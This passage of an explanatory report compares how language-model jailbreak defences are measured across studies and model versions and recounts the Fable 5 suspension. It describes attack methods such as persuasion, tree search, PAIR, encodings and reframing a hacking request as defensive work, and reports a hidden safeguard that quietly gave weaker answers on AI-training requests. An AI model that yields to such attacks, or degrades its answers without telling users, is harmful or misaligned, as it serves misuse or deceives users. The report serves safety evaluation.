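Anthropic estimates that the final system adds about 1 per cent to the computing a model needs, down from 23.7 per cent for the first generation. The improvement in refusals is less clear. The company describes the fall from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent as an 87 per cent drop, but the first-generation system in the table refused only 0.073 per cent of traffic, which would make the drop about a third. Hardware defences against Spectre v2 also had less overhead than the software they replaced, yet they did not remove the cause, so lower overhead does not show that Anthropic has found a fix for the whole class of attacks.

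The final system appears more robust than the first generation, but the improvement is harder to measure. In an estimated 1,736 hours, testers found no universal jailbreak and one high-risk flaw, which took 30 hours to discover. At the first generation's rate, the same number of attempts would have produced three or four high-risk flaws. With numbers this small, some of the difference could be luck. Cunningham and colleagues do not give an overall success rate for the final system to compare with the first generation's 4.4 per cent.

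Whether a universal jailbreak is found also depends on who is looking. The original testers found none for the first-generation prototype, but testers in the later comparison found four techniques that got a less strict version to answer all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours each. Participants in the reward programme found none for the two-stage system without the probe, but experts outside the programme found some with substantial effort and automated tools. The final system could have similar weaknesses that 1,736 hours of testing did not find.

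All of these tests concerned weapons. Harmful and harmless requests are much more alike when the subject is cyberattacks, so a classifier for those may not have the same low refusal rates.

### Why old attacks overstate a defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) defeated 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

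A new defence's test results can be accurate and still mislead. Many developers test on public collections of prompts that jailbroke earlier models. They can read these prompts and train against them, so a low attack success rate may show only that the defence blocks those particular prompts. The people who wrote the prompts were also trying to beat a different system and had no chance to adapt to the new one.

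A static test measures how many old attacks still work, while a system's security depends on the best attack anyone can find. Some developers also run automated attacks that search for new prompts, but they often use a general-purpose method with little computing power and do not adapt it to the defence. Anthropic's classifiers stopped more than 95 per cent of prepared attacks, yet participants in its public challenge, who could keep revising their attacks, found a universal jailbreak within a week.

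Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much effort that would take. A defence their attackers broke might still stop someone with less skill or money. Anthropic recorded how many hours and attempts it took to find each jailbreak, so its tests are more informative about the effort required.

### The same attack in a different operating state

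A test can also mislead because of the condition the model is in. Companies that build on a language model usually give it a system prompt, standing instructions that might tell it to act as a translator or use a casual tone. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked whether ordinary instructions like these affect resistance to jailbreaks in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*. They use "operational state" to mean the condition a model is in as a result of earlier instructions and conversation.

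The experiment, published in August 2026, covered seven open models and three established attack methods. For each model, the researchers prepared attacks for 50 harmful requests with no system prompt. They then replayed the attacks unchanged on the model in its default state and in five others, where the system prompt gave it a personality, such as agreeable or extraverted. None of the personalities was meant to affect safety, and without a jailbreak the models refused every harmful request in all six states.

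One attack on Llama 2 7B succeeded 2 per cent of the time in the default state and 58 per cent of the time in another state. A different attack on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 54 per cent of the time by default but 2 per cent of the time in its most resistant state.

In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one of the five personalities made the model more vulnerable than it was by default. This doesn't show that default settings are unusually safe. If the default were no safer than the personalities, at least one of the five would still be worse in about five cases out of six, or 17 to 18 of the 21. The size of the changes matters more, because one measurement of a model's vulnerability can be far from its vulnerability in other settings.

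For example, this could mislead someone choosing between two versions of Llama 3. One attack had default success rates of 88 and 90 per cent against them. Across the other five states, its success rate ranged from 72 to 84 per cent against the older version and from 38 to 86 per cent against the newer one.

No personality was consistently dangerous, so developers could not solve the problem by avoiding particular ones. The same personality description raised the attack success rate on Llama 2 7B by 56 percentage points under one attack, by 4 under another and not at all under the third. Park and colleagues also tried 15 role instructions that users had shared online for everyday purposes. On one model with a default success rate of 14 per cent, their effects ranged from a fall of 10 points to a rise of 50.

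The team trained a probe to predict, from that model's internal activity just before it began to answer, whether a jailbreak would succeed. States that moved the activity further in the direction the probe associated with success had higher success rates, with a correlation of 0.94. One possible explanation is that the instructions change how close the model is to refusing before the attack takes effect, though a correlation cannot establish this.

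The models were small, mostly from 2023 and 2024, and had no safety classifiers. Commercial systems may vary less. But the experiment shows that a developer who patches a jailbreak and tests the patch only with default settings won't know whether it holds once a customer has added instructions. The leak-finding program Revizor left a similar gap by checking processors only with interrupts off.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of training data

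The defences described so far leave the model with the knowledge an attacker wants. A developer could instead try to stop the model from learning it, just as the bookshop could have removed the endings from its chatbot's material. This is the available remedy most like switching off speculation in a processor, because it also gives up part of what the product can do.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on unfiltered text and others on text from which the team had removed documents related to biological threats. A program flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list. In the stricter version, the team discarded every flagged document, which was 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. In the other version, for the final stage of training, the team kept the flagged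 documents that a small classifier rated harmless. Filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with biology questions that are harmless in themselves but closely related to dangerous knowledge. Multiple-choice tests can overstate what a model knows; always picking the longest answer on this one would score 46 per cent. So they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version of the test in which the model never saw the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. The team observed no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

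The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models further, as anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do. Earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps of such training. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens, or pieces of words, from texts on the missing subject. The team also tested circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a trained model's processing of a harmful subject. Further training on unrelated encyclopaedia text quickly undid it, which suggests that it had only hidden the knowledge. The same training did not restore the filtered models' knowledge.

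Filtering facts out of the training data comes close to fixing the whole class of jailbreaks, since no rewording of a request can draw out facts a model has never learned. But the filtered models still answered well when the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the prompt. A model with a search tool might find such a passage itself, although a user who can search for it may not need the model's help. Adding circuit breaking stopped the models from using supplied passages, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that combined further training with a supplied passage.

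O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that resistance to 10,000 steps is also modest in absolute terms, because an attacker who can run a hundred steps can probably run many more. They think the attacker would find it harder to obtain good training text. The harmless research collection they used, together with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to produce.

The experiment used small models with much less training than commercial ones. A larger model might work out some of the missing facts from related material that the filter left in, but the team did not test this. The team also did not establish what else the filter removed. Standard tests showed no general loss of ability, but they may not reveal gaps in legitimate, specialised biology.

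Filtering training data also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. When other researchers removed abusive and other harmful text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific facts come from few documents, so a filter can remove most of them, whereas a model can pick up a tendency to be abusive or to comply with harmful requests from almost anywhere.

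This limits the remedy to subjects where a developer can separate the dangerous material from the useful. A chatbot for the general public could probably do without detailed knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous, but removing knowledge of software flaws would also stop a model from helping people fix them. For biology, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could keep the sensitive material in a separate database and let the model consult it only for trusted users. A jailbreak of the public version could then reveal much less, but the developer would have to protect the database and the accounts with access to it.

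## Jailbreak tests repeated across model versions

Laboratory experiments show how a defence performs when researchers first attack it. To learn whether the safeguards on released models keep improving, testers have to run the same attacks on one version after another. The few testers who have done this found that developers have nearly stopped some kinds of attack, while resistance to others has gone up and down between versions.

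### Early comparisons of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) tested the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 on 100 questions that the model should not answer, using a popular role-play jailbreak. The share of questions it answered fell from 78 per cent in March to 31 per cent in June. For GPT-3.5, an older model, the share fell only from 100 to 96 per cent.

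The researchers concluded that GPT-4's update had made it more robust. But they found that the June version was much worse at following harmless instructions, such as requests to answer in an exact format. Role-play attacks work only if the model follows instructions, so this loss of ability may explain some of the improvement.

OpenAI also seems to have blocked particular wordings. *Do Anything Now* (2023) tested jailbreaks shared online against three versions of GPT-3.5. Prompts from the largest communities worked about as well on the June 2023 version as on the March version, but stopped working on the November version. That version also refused harmless questions, such as what 1 + 1 is, when they were asked with the same prompts, so it was probably reacting to the wording and not to harmful content. Three jailbreaks from smaller communities still succeeded more than 80 per cent of the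 time.

*JailbreakRadar* (2024) repeated its tests every two weeks. GPT-4's results were fairly stable. On GPT-3.5, every attack except PAIR became less effective over time. PAIR uses a second model to rewrite the prompt after each refusal, so it has no fixed wording that a developer could block.

### Three Anthropic models under the same attacks

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, compared three much newer Anthropic models, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Franco heads the AI Security Lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. The study used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, including cybersecurity, child safety and economic crime. An open model without safety restrictions wrote the attacks, with no human expert involved.

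One model flagged answers that looked harmful, and a panel of five models from five companies then judged them. Franco counted an attack as successful only if at least four of the five agreed. The panel rejected many of the flagged answers, including more than 80 per cent of those from one set of attacks on Opus 4.8. A single automated judge could therefore have given much higher success rates.

Two of the attack methods were run in full on all three models, with 15,652 attempts on each model. In these matched tests, the newest model, Fable 5.1, did worst, with an attack success rate of 8.19 per cent, compared with 5.76 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 2.72 per cent for Fable 5. With so many attempts, sampling luck explains very little of these differences.

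| Attack | How it works | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | Tries several versions of a prompt and develops the most promising | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion | Makes one attempt with a persuasive framing | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Repeated refinement (PAIR) | Rewrites a prompt after each refusal | 7.66% | 4.70% | No test |
| Static obfuscation | Applies a fixed disguise, such as an encoding | 0.17% | 0.04% | No test |

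The figures for repeated refinement are a rough guide because Franco ran that attack on only part of the request list and covered more of it for Opus 4.8 than for Fable 5.

In 46,956 attempts on each model, static obfuscation produced only 80 harmful answers from Opus 4.8 and 17 from Fable 5. In 2023, Wei and colleagues had found that GPT-4 answered some harmful requests written in a common encoding, so developers appear to have blocked a whole group of variants since then. Franco did not run these attacks on Fable 5.1, so these tests don't show whether the protection lasted into that version.

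If the figures are right, resistance to persuasion did not last. Successes rose from 33 against Fable 5 to 597 against Fable 5.1, an 18-fold increase. Persuasion takes the least effort of the adaptable methods because it needs neither feedback nor repeated attempts, yet it worked nearly as well as tree search against Fable 5.1.

The three models also had different weak points. In the matched tests, attackers got Opus 4.8 to help develop software exploits in 21.9 per cent of attempts, but never succeeded with either Fable model. Fable 5.1 was weakest on psychological manipulation, where 45.6 per cent of attempts succeeded. Attacks succeeded least often against Fable 5 overall, but it did worst of the three on misinformation, at 21.7 per cent.

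In the child safety category, a gain against one attack was almost cancelled out by a loss against another. Under tree search, the success rate fell from 10.2 per cent for Fable 5 to 5.5 per cent for Fable 5.1, which Franco takes as evidence that targeted repairs work. But persuasion succeeded 34 times against the newer model and only once against the older one. Across both attacks, successes fell only from 77 to 75.

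### How unanswered prompts affect the comparison

Opus 4.8 gave a non-empty response to 91.0 per cent of the matched attempts, Fable 5 to 56.1 per cent and Fable 5.1 to 76.4 per cent. Empty responses cannot be harmful, so they lower the attack success rate.

Suppose two chatbots each receive 100 attacks. One replies to all of them and gives ten harmful answers. The other replies to only 50 and gives five. Attacks succeed half as often against the second chatbot, but both chatbots gave harmful answers to one in ten of the attacks they replied to.

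Most of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 under tree search also disappeared when only the attempts that drew a response were counted. The success rates were then 10.13 per cent for Opus 4.8, 9.74 per cent for Fable 5 and 12.07 per cent for Fable 5.1. The paper's discussion of its limitations describes the remaining gap between the two Fable models as zero, but its results show a difference of 2.33 percentage points.

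The result was different for persuasion, which succeeded in 3.07 per cent of the attempts that drew a response from Opus 4.8, 0.69 per cent for Fable 5 and 9.50 per cent for Fable 5.1. Unanswered prompts therefore do not explain why persuasion worked so much better on Fable 5.1.

The adjusted figures do not show that Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 are equally safe under tree search. An attacker who gets no reply gets no help, so not replying is itself a protection. The two models also replied to different sets of prompts. If Fable 5 tended not to reply to the most dangerous prompts, the attempts it did answer cannot be fairly compared with those Opus 4.8 answered.

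Franco attacked the models from outside and could not tell why Fable 5 gave no answer. The model itself may have declined, or a safety classifier, such as the one Anthropic added in June 2026, may have blocked the exchange. If a classifier was responsible, an attacker who got past it might find the underlying model no harder to break than Opus 4.8. The classifier would then mitigate the model's weakness without fixing it.

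### The attacker changed between rounds

Franco tested Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together, then tested Fable 5.1 some months later with a newer model writing the attacks. A better attacker would have raised the success rate against Fable 5.1 even if its safeguards were as good as Fable 5's, so a difference between the two Fable results can't be attributed to the safeguards alone.

Franco gives two reasons to think the change of attacker explains only part of the increase. The two attacking models were similar in size and came from the same family. A stronger attacker should have helped about equally with every method, but successes rose 18-fold under persuasion and less than twofold under tree search.

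That last argument may not hold, because an attacking model that writes better could help persuasion attacks much more than tree search. A persuasion attack gets one attempt, so it depends heavily on how well the attacking model writes. In tree search, the attacker can use the target's replies to improve on a poor first attempt.

Franco also points out that a stronger attacker should not have made any model look safer, yet Fable 5.1 did better than Fable 5 on child safety under tree search. However, the model that scored answers during the search also changed. The panel confirmed 94 per cent of the answers the new scorer flagged, compared with 60 per cent of those flagged for Fable 5. The new scorer may have been stricter about what it flagged and so missed more harmful answers, which the panel would not have seen.

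Franco's rule of four votes out of five also affects part of the ranking. Fable 5 had the lowest success rate under every voting rule. Fable 5.1 did worst when at least three votes were required, but Opus 4.8 did worst when one or two were enough. Nobody has checked a large sample of the panel's decisions by hand.

Franco considers the direction of the change from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 more reliable than its size. Franco has not retested Fable 5 with the newer model as the attacker, which would show how much the choice of attacker affected the results. Fable 5.1's regression on persuasion is therefore likely but not established.

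### FAR.AI's tests of ready-made jailbreaks

FAR.AI tested seven models from four developers in the weeks of June 29 and July 13, 2026, for its *AI Security Leaderboard*. The team collected 67 techniques, such as fictional settings, appeals to false authority and encodings, mostly from public sources. It combined them into 1,500 jailbreaks, 1,000 at random and 500 on the advice of an experienced tester.

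The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. FAR.AI called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on at least 75 per cent of the 72 requests in any one domain. A jailbreak that works only on cyber requests can therefore count as universal. To save money, the team first tried every jailbreak on a few requests, then ran the full set only for the jailbreaks that did well.

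*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, reports that random search found enough universal jailbreaks in two of the four newest models tested to estimate the cost of finding each one. The search found none in the other two, for which the announcement estimates a minimum cost of $14,000.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert choices | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
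|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | At least $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | At least $14,000 |

Even if none of 1,000 random combinations succeeds, standard statistical methods allow that up to about four in every thousand could still work. The costs also assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend.

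The expert's combinations of techniques worked far more often than random ones, but mostly where random ones also worked. Where random combinations did well against Grok or Gemini, the expert's did even better. Knowing which techniques to combine made existing weaknesses easier to exploit but uncovered few new ones.

FAR.AI also tested three earlier models. It found no universal jailbreaks in Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 either, so the test was too easy to show whether Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are more robust than those models. The test could still have detected a large regression, but it found none.

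Ten of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had at least about as many as Grok 4.3, and random search found more overall. The improvement in biology evidently did not extend to the other domains, although many of the same techniques work in several of them. A fix for whatever the jailbreaks have in common should have reduced all the counts.

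Some effective biology jailbreaks may remain despite the count of zero. FAR.AI had people check 600 of its automated judgements and found that the judge had missed about a third of the real successes in biology. A jailbreak that always worked could therefore score about 67 per cent, below the 75 per cent threshold. The fall from ten to zero is still evidence of an improvement, because the same judge assessed both versions.

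FAR.AI adapted most of the techniques instead of copying prompts word for word. The team expected exact copies to work less well because providers patch widely circulated wording, while the mechanism behind it still works in a new prompt. This was an assumption, not a result of the test, but it fits other evidence. GPT-3.5 came to refuse even simple arithmetic when the request used a well-known jailbreak wording, and hundreds of reworded jailbreaks worked on Grok and Gemini.

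### Why Fable 5 scored zero in one study and not in the other

Franco got 620 harmful answers from Fable 5 across all four attack methods, while FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it. The two results are compatible because the studies used different attacks, covered different subjects and counted different things.

FAR.AI used only static attacks, because adaptive ones would have cost too much to run on so many combinations. Franco's static disguises also failed almost every time against Fable 5, and nearly all of the 620 harmful answers came from other methods.

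The tests also differed in subject. FAR.AI tested only requests about weapons and cyberattacks, where it believes developers have put the most work into safeguards. Franco's requests also included subjects such as hate speech, fraud and misinformation. In the matched tests, Fable 5 gave harmful answers to 0.28 per cent of the cybersecurity attempts.

Finally, Franco counted every harmful answer, while FAR.AI counted only techniques that worked on most of the requests in a domain. An attack that succeeded on one request in ten would add hundreds of harmful answers to Franco's total and nothing to FAR.AI's. Such an attack may be enough for someone who wants one particular answer, but someone who needs reliable help through all the stages of making a weapon would benefit much more from a universal jailbreak.

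### How long experts take to find a universal jailbreak

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its own experts need to break a model's safeguards. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and reports a 40-fold increase in the time needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse. Davies (2025), who leads AISI's testing team, said in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours.

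Even so, AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. The stronger safeguards made attacks slower but left them possible, as the Spectre patches did on AMD's Zen 2 processors.

The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls the increase a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations. But the figure covers two models and one kind of misuse, and safeguards have not improved equally across developers or types of misuse. Davies said the newest models from some developers took about 30 minutes to break and those from others about five hours. Safeguards against biological misuse took about five hours to break, compared with ten minutes for those against other harmful content.

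Davies attributed the improvement to developers' work on particular kinds of request. Across the models AISI had tested, differences in general capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks, so a more capable version is not necessarily harder to jailbreak. FAR.AI similarly attributes the strongest safeguards in its tests to more than a year of work on several layers of defence.

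In May 2026, The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that Davies's team had recently broken the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. The team took about six hours to get hacking tips. This time isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the subject was different and the newspaper did not describe the result as a universal jailbreak.

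Any measure based on experts' time has two further problems. Experts gain experience and build better tools, so a safeguard that takes as long to break as its predecessor may be stronger. The time to a first success also depends partly on luck. A search that took six hours might have taken two or twelve if the team had tried its ideas in a different order.

### Changing benchmarks

A benchmark can compare models more fairly by giving them all the same test, but only while the test stays the same. MLCommons, a consortium that develops standard tests for AI systems, changed its jailbreak benchmark substantially between versions 0.5 and 1.0.

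Version 0.5 introduced a measure called the resilience gap. Testers give a model a harmful request on its own, then the same request inside a jailbreak. The gap is the increase in the share of unsafe answers. Version 0.7 was a new classification of attacks and included no model tests. Version 1.0 added new procedures for choosing requests, attacks and models, and a new standard for judging answers.

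*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports results for eight open-weight models. On average, the models gave unsafe answers to 11.08 per cent of the plain requests and 18.65 per cent of the jailbreaks, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. If a newer model had a smaller gap in version 1.0 of the benchmark than its predecessor had in version 0.5, the difference could come from the model, the attacks or the judging.

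Researchers do not agree on what counts as a successful jailbreak. Some count any answer that is not an explicit refusal, while others require a real attempt to help or an answer that achieves the harmful aim. Partly because of these differences, Maple and colleagues could not always reproduce the success rates in the papers that first described the attacks. Their own automated judge tended to classify safe answers as unsafe.

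Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreaks than to the plain requests. They may have been robust, they may have failed to understand the disguised requests, or they may have recognised the style of a jailbreak and refused regardless of its content. A model that refused because of the style would also refuse harmless requests written that way, as GPT-3.5 did in 2023, so its better score would partly reflect a less useful model.

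When a benchmark changes, testers can keep results comparable by running the old models on the new test, as long as those models are still available. MLCommons plans to change its selection of models and attacks again in version 1.1, so models scored under version 1.0 will have to be rerun to be comparable. It also keeps its attack prompts secret so that developers cannot train against them, but this makes it harder for outsiders to repeat the test.

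### Varying answers to the same prompt

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request on one attempt and answer it on the next. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Larsen in which this randomness changed a model's decision on about a quarter of prompts.

Suppose a jailbreak works one time in ten on each of two versions of a model. A tester who tries it once on each version has an 18 per cent chance of seeing it work on one and fail on the other. Half of those cases will look like an improvement and half like a regression, although the success rate is the same. With ten attempts on each version, the tester still has a 35 per cent chance of seeing no successes on a given version and wrongly concluding that it is immune.

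In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 models, collecting ten responses to each prompt. They recorded the average score, which shows how reliably a jailbreak works, and the highest, which shows what an attacker could get by trying repeatedly. Two studies could draw different conclusions from identical responses if one used the average and the other the highest.

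### Differences between training runs

Training itself is another source of chance, and repeated attempts cannot remove it. Chang and colleagues asked whether two models with the same training data and the same safety training would have the same weaknesses. They started with 75 existing models, three trained separately on each of 25 collections of text. They then gave each model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order, which produced 150 models.

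The team collected 20 responses from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. For each pair of models, it calculated the correlation in which prompts worked, with 1 meaning a perfect match. Pairs from the same original training run had an average correlation of 0.984. Pairs from separate runs on the same text had a correlation of 0.811, barely higher than the 0.779 for models trained on different text.

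The researchers also repeated one of the original runs from the same random starting point. The resulting models agreed with the first ones only slightly more than models from separate runs did. Small differences in how the hardware did the calculations were enough to change which jailbreaks worked.

Chang and colleagues' results show that regression testing with old jailbreaks could mislead a developer, because jailbreaks can become less reliable without anyone patching them. Among jailbreaks that worked at least nine times in ten on one model, only 60.9 per cent were as reliable on a model from another training run on the same text. Some of this drop was random variation in the responses, since the figure was only 75.0 per cent even for models from the same run.

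The new model may also have weaknesses that the old one lacked. The most effective of 91 attack templates stayed the most effective in 67 per cent of pairs from the same run, but in only 27 per cent of pairs from separate runs. A developer who retests only the templates that worked best on the old model could see their success rates fall and miss the template that works best on the new one.

These models had at most one billion parameters, far fewer than commercial ones, and nobody has repeated the experiment at a larger scale. If Fable 5.1 came from further training of Fable 5 rather than a new training run, this kind of chance probably explains little of the difference between them.

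### Too few versions

A tester needs more than two versions of a model to tell whether a difference between versions is part of a trend. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) studied a related problem, security flaws in the code that models write. It tested 32 models from seven families, with three successive versions in each family. Each model attempted each of 119 programming tasks 100 times.

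In every family, the newest version wrote more code that was both working and secure than the earliest version. Yet some of the newest models again made memory and integer errors that their predecessors had stopped making. The overall score hid these regressions, much as a total for all five domains would hide Grok 4.5's improvement in biology. Santos de Moura and colleagues therefore recommend comparing versions separately for each type of weakness. They also cite Liu and colleagues, who found that updates to GPT, Llama and Qwen models did not consistently make them more robust to attack.

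Jailbreak researchers have no record as long or as detailed for current commercial models. FAR.AI compared two versions of Grok. Franco's study covers three models, but only Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 are successive releases under the same name, and they faced different attackers. Testing a third Fable model with the same attacks would help show whether Fable 5.1's weakness to persuasion was a temporary lapse or Fable 5 had been unusually resistant.

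## The Fable 5 suspension and other documented jailbreak fixes

Repeated tests can show that a model has become harder or easier to jailbreak, but they rarely show what its developer changed. Much more is publicly known about one patch, because a dispute with the US government led Anthropic to explain it. The company released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, withdrew it on June 12 after a report of a jailbreak, and brought it back on July 1 with a new safety classifier.

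### A wide safety margin at launch

Anthropic had said repeatedly that models of this class were too skilled at hacking for general release. Fable 5 was such a model with stronger safeguards. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on those safeguards by moving staff from other teams. When a classifier flagged a request, the system passed it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, so the user got a weaker answer instead of none. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that the safeguards triggered in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average. People working in biology or security probably ran into them far more often.

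The safeguards did well in tests before the launch. The Hacker News (2026) describes an internal test in which the classifiers stopped the model from making any progress on offensive security tasks, though nobody tried to evade the safeguards. An outside partner tried 30 public jailbreak techniques and got no harmful answers, but this result covered only single requests, not longer conversations. Separately, Anthropic's own staff, the US government, AISI and private organisations attacked the model for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) still says that someone will likely find one eventually.

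Much of this resistance came from the safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block on purpose. Without it, any dangerous request that a classifier narrowly misjudged as harmless would get through. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The bookshop could do the same by having its chatbot refuse every question about the last third of a novel, although most of those pages contain no spoilers. A customer who got a question past the filter might then learn only who comes to dinner a few chapters before the end, which Anthropic would call a minor jailbreak. A trick that revealed the ending of one novel would be a narrow harmful jailbreak, and a trick that worked for every novel would be universal. With a wider margin, more of the successful tricks are minor, but the chatbot also refuses more reasonable questions.

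Users immediately noticed how wide the margin was. *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, said the filters were almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model and gave the question "What is protein?" as an example.

Fable 5 launched with a hidden safeguard that gave users worse answers when they asked for help training advanced language models. After a backlash, Anthropic announced within two days of the launch that it would openly pass these requests to Opus 4.8. The company said it had hidden the safeguard because "visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust" (quoted in Willison, 2026). A visible refusal gives an attacker the feedback that an adaptive attack needs. Hiding the safeguard removes some of that feedback, but honest users then cannot tell whether they are getting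 the model's best answer.

### Disputed claims in the first days

Shortly after the launch, Pliny the Liberator, an online figure known for jailbreaking models, claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 and obtained information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, offering screenshots as evidence. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It also said that a wider review of recent use had found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to produce dangerous content.

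Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic said Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which is possible with nearly all language models, and that this does not disable the classifiers, which run separately. If so, the method got past some of the model's safety training but not the classifiers, which Anthropic relies on for the worst risks. It would still be a jailbreak in the ordinary sense of getting help the model was meant to refuse. Readers can't tell from the screenshots which model wrote an answer or whether a real attacker would have gained anything, so they can't judge from them how serious it was.

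0DIN, a company with its own tool for scanning models for such weaknesses, tested Fable 5 against a catalogue of known jailbreaks and reported that 11 worked. It had counted 130 on Opus 4.7 and 91 on Opus 4.8. The drop suggests progress against known attacks. However, the suspension cut the testing short, so 11 is a minimum, and the shorter test may explain some of the drop.

Anthropic and the press accounts based on officials and company insiders all attribute the suspension to a report by researchers at Amazon. 0DIN instead named Pliny's jailbreak as the immediate cause.

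### From the Amazon report to the suspension

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 in the days after its release. Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris to review the researchers' report, and she described the experiment in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code with vulnerabilities they had planted. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems but complied when the researchers presented the work as a defensive task. They then needed several manual steps to turn the model's answers into scripts for testing repairs. According to Anthropic, the model also wrote code in one case that demonstrated how an attacker could exploit a vulnerability.

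Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding, according to Herrera and Nolan's Fortune article *The week that changed AI* (2026). On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. Jassy also told Bessent that the hacking abilities of all the leading models worried him. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). S&P Global reported that a Commerce Department undersecretary, when later questioned in Congress, would neither confirm nor deny a Wall Street Journal report on Jassy's role.

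There are conflicting accounts of the next morning. An official told Axios that the administration had spoken with Anthropic for hours early on Friday, trying to get it to withdraw the model. A person close to Anthropic told Fortune that the government had given no earlier sign that it saw Fable 5 as a national security threat. Anthropic's side says the company was told in a 1 p.m. call that it had 90 minutes to take both models down.

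The formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a government licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone by about 10 p.m.

### Whether the jailbreak justified the order

Officials did not publish their evidence, and their reasons are known mostly from anonymous remarks to reporters. The officials believed that the bypass gave access to parts of Mythos that threatened national security. One official told Axios that the administration did not see other companies' models as comparable threats because none had passed Mythos's level. Another person familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem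 or pausing access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated.

Anthropic objected that the demonstration had found only a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. In its own tests, many weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried on the single exploit produced the same demonstration as Fable 5. The company also argued that recalling every model with one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments", because all safeguards in the industry have such weaknesses. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted this done through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

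About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls. According to Kahn (2026) in Fortune, they argued that Anthropic's models were good but not uniquely good at finding flaws, and that taking them away from defenders was dangerous while Chinese models were advancing. Most signatories had not read Amazon's report. Moussouris, who had read it, said she appeared to be the only outside expert who had.

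Anthropic has the stronger argument about what the report demonstrated, since an attacker gains little from a jailbreak that yields what older models already provide. But the officials also worried about what else the same method could get the model to do. Fable 5's safeguards blocked public access to abilities that Anthropic itself had called too dangerous to release, and outsiders had found a simple way past one of those safeguards within days. The report contained no dangerous output, but further effort might have produced some. Neither side has published a test of what else the method could extract, so it remains unclear whether the officials' worry was justified.

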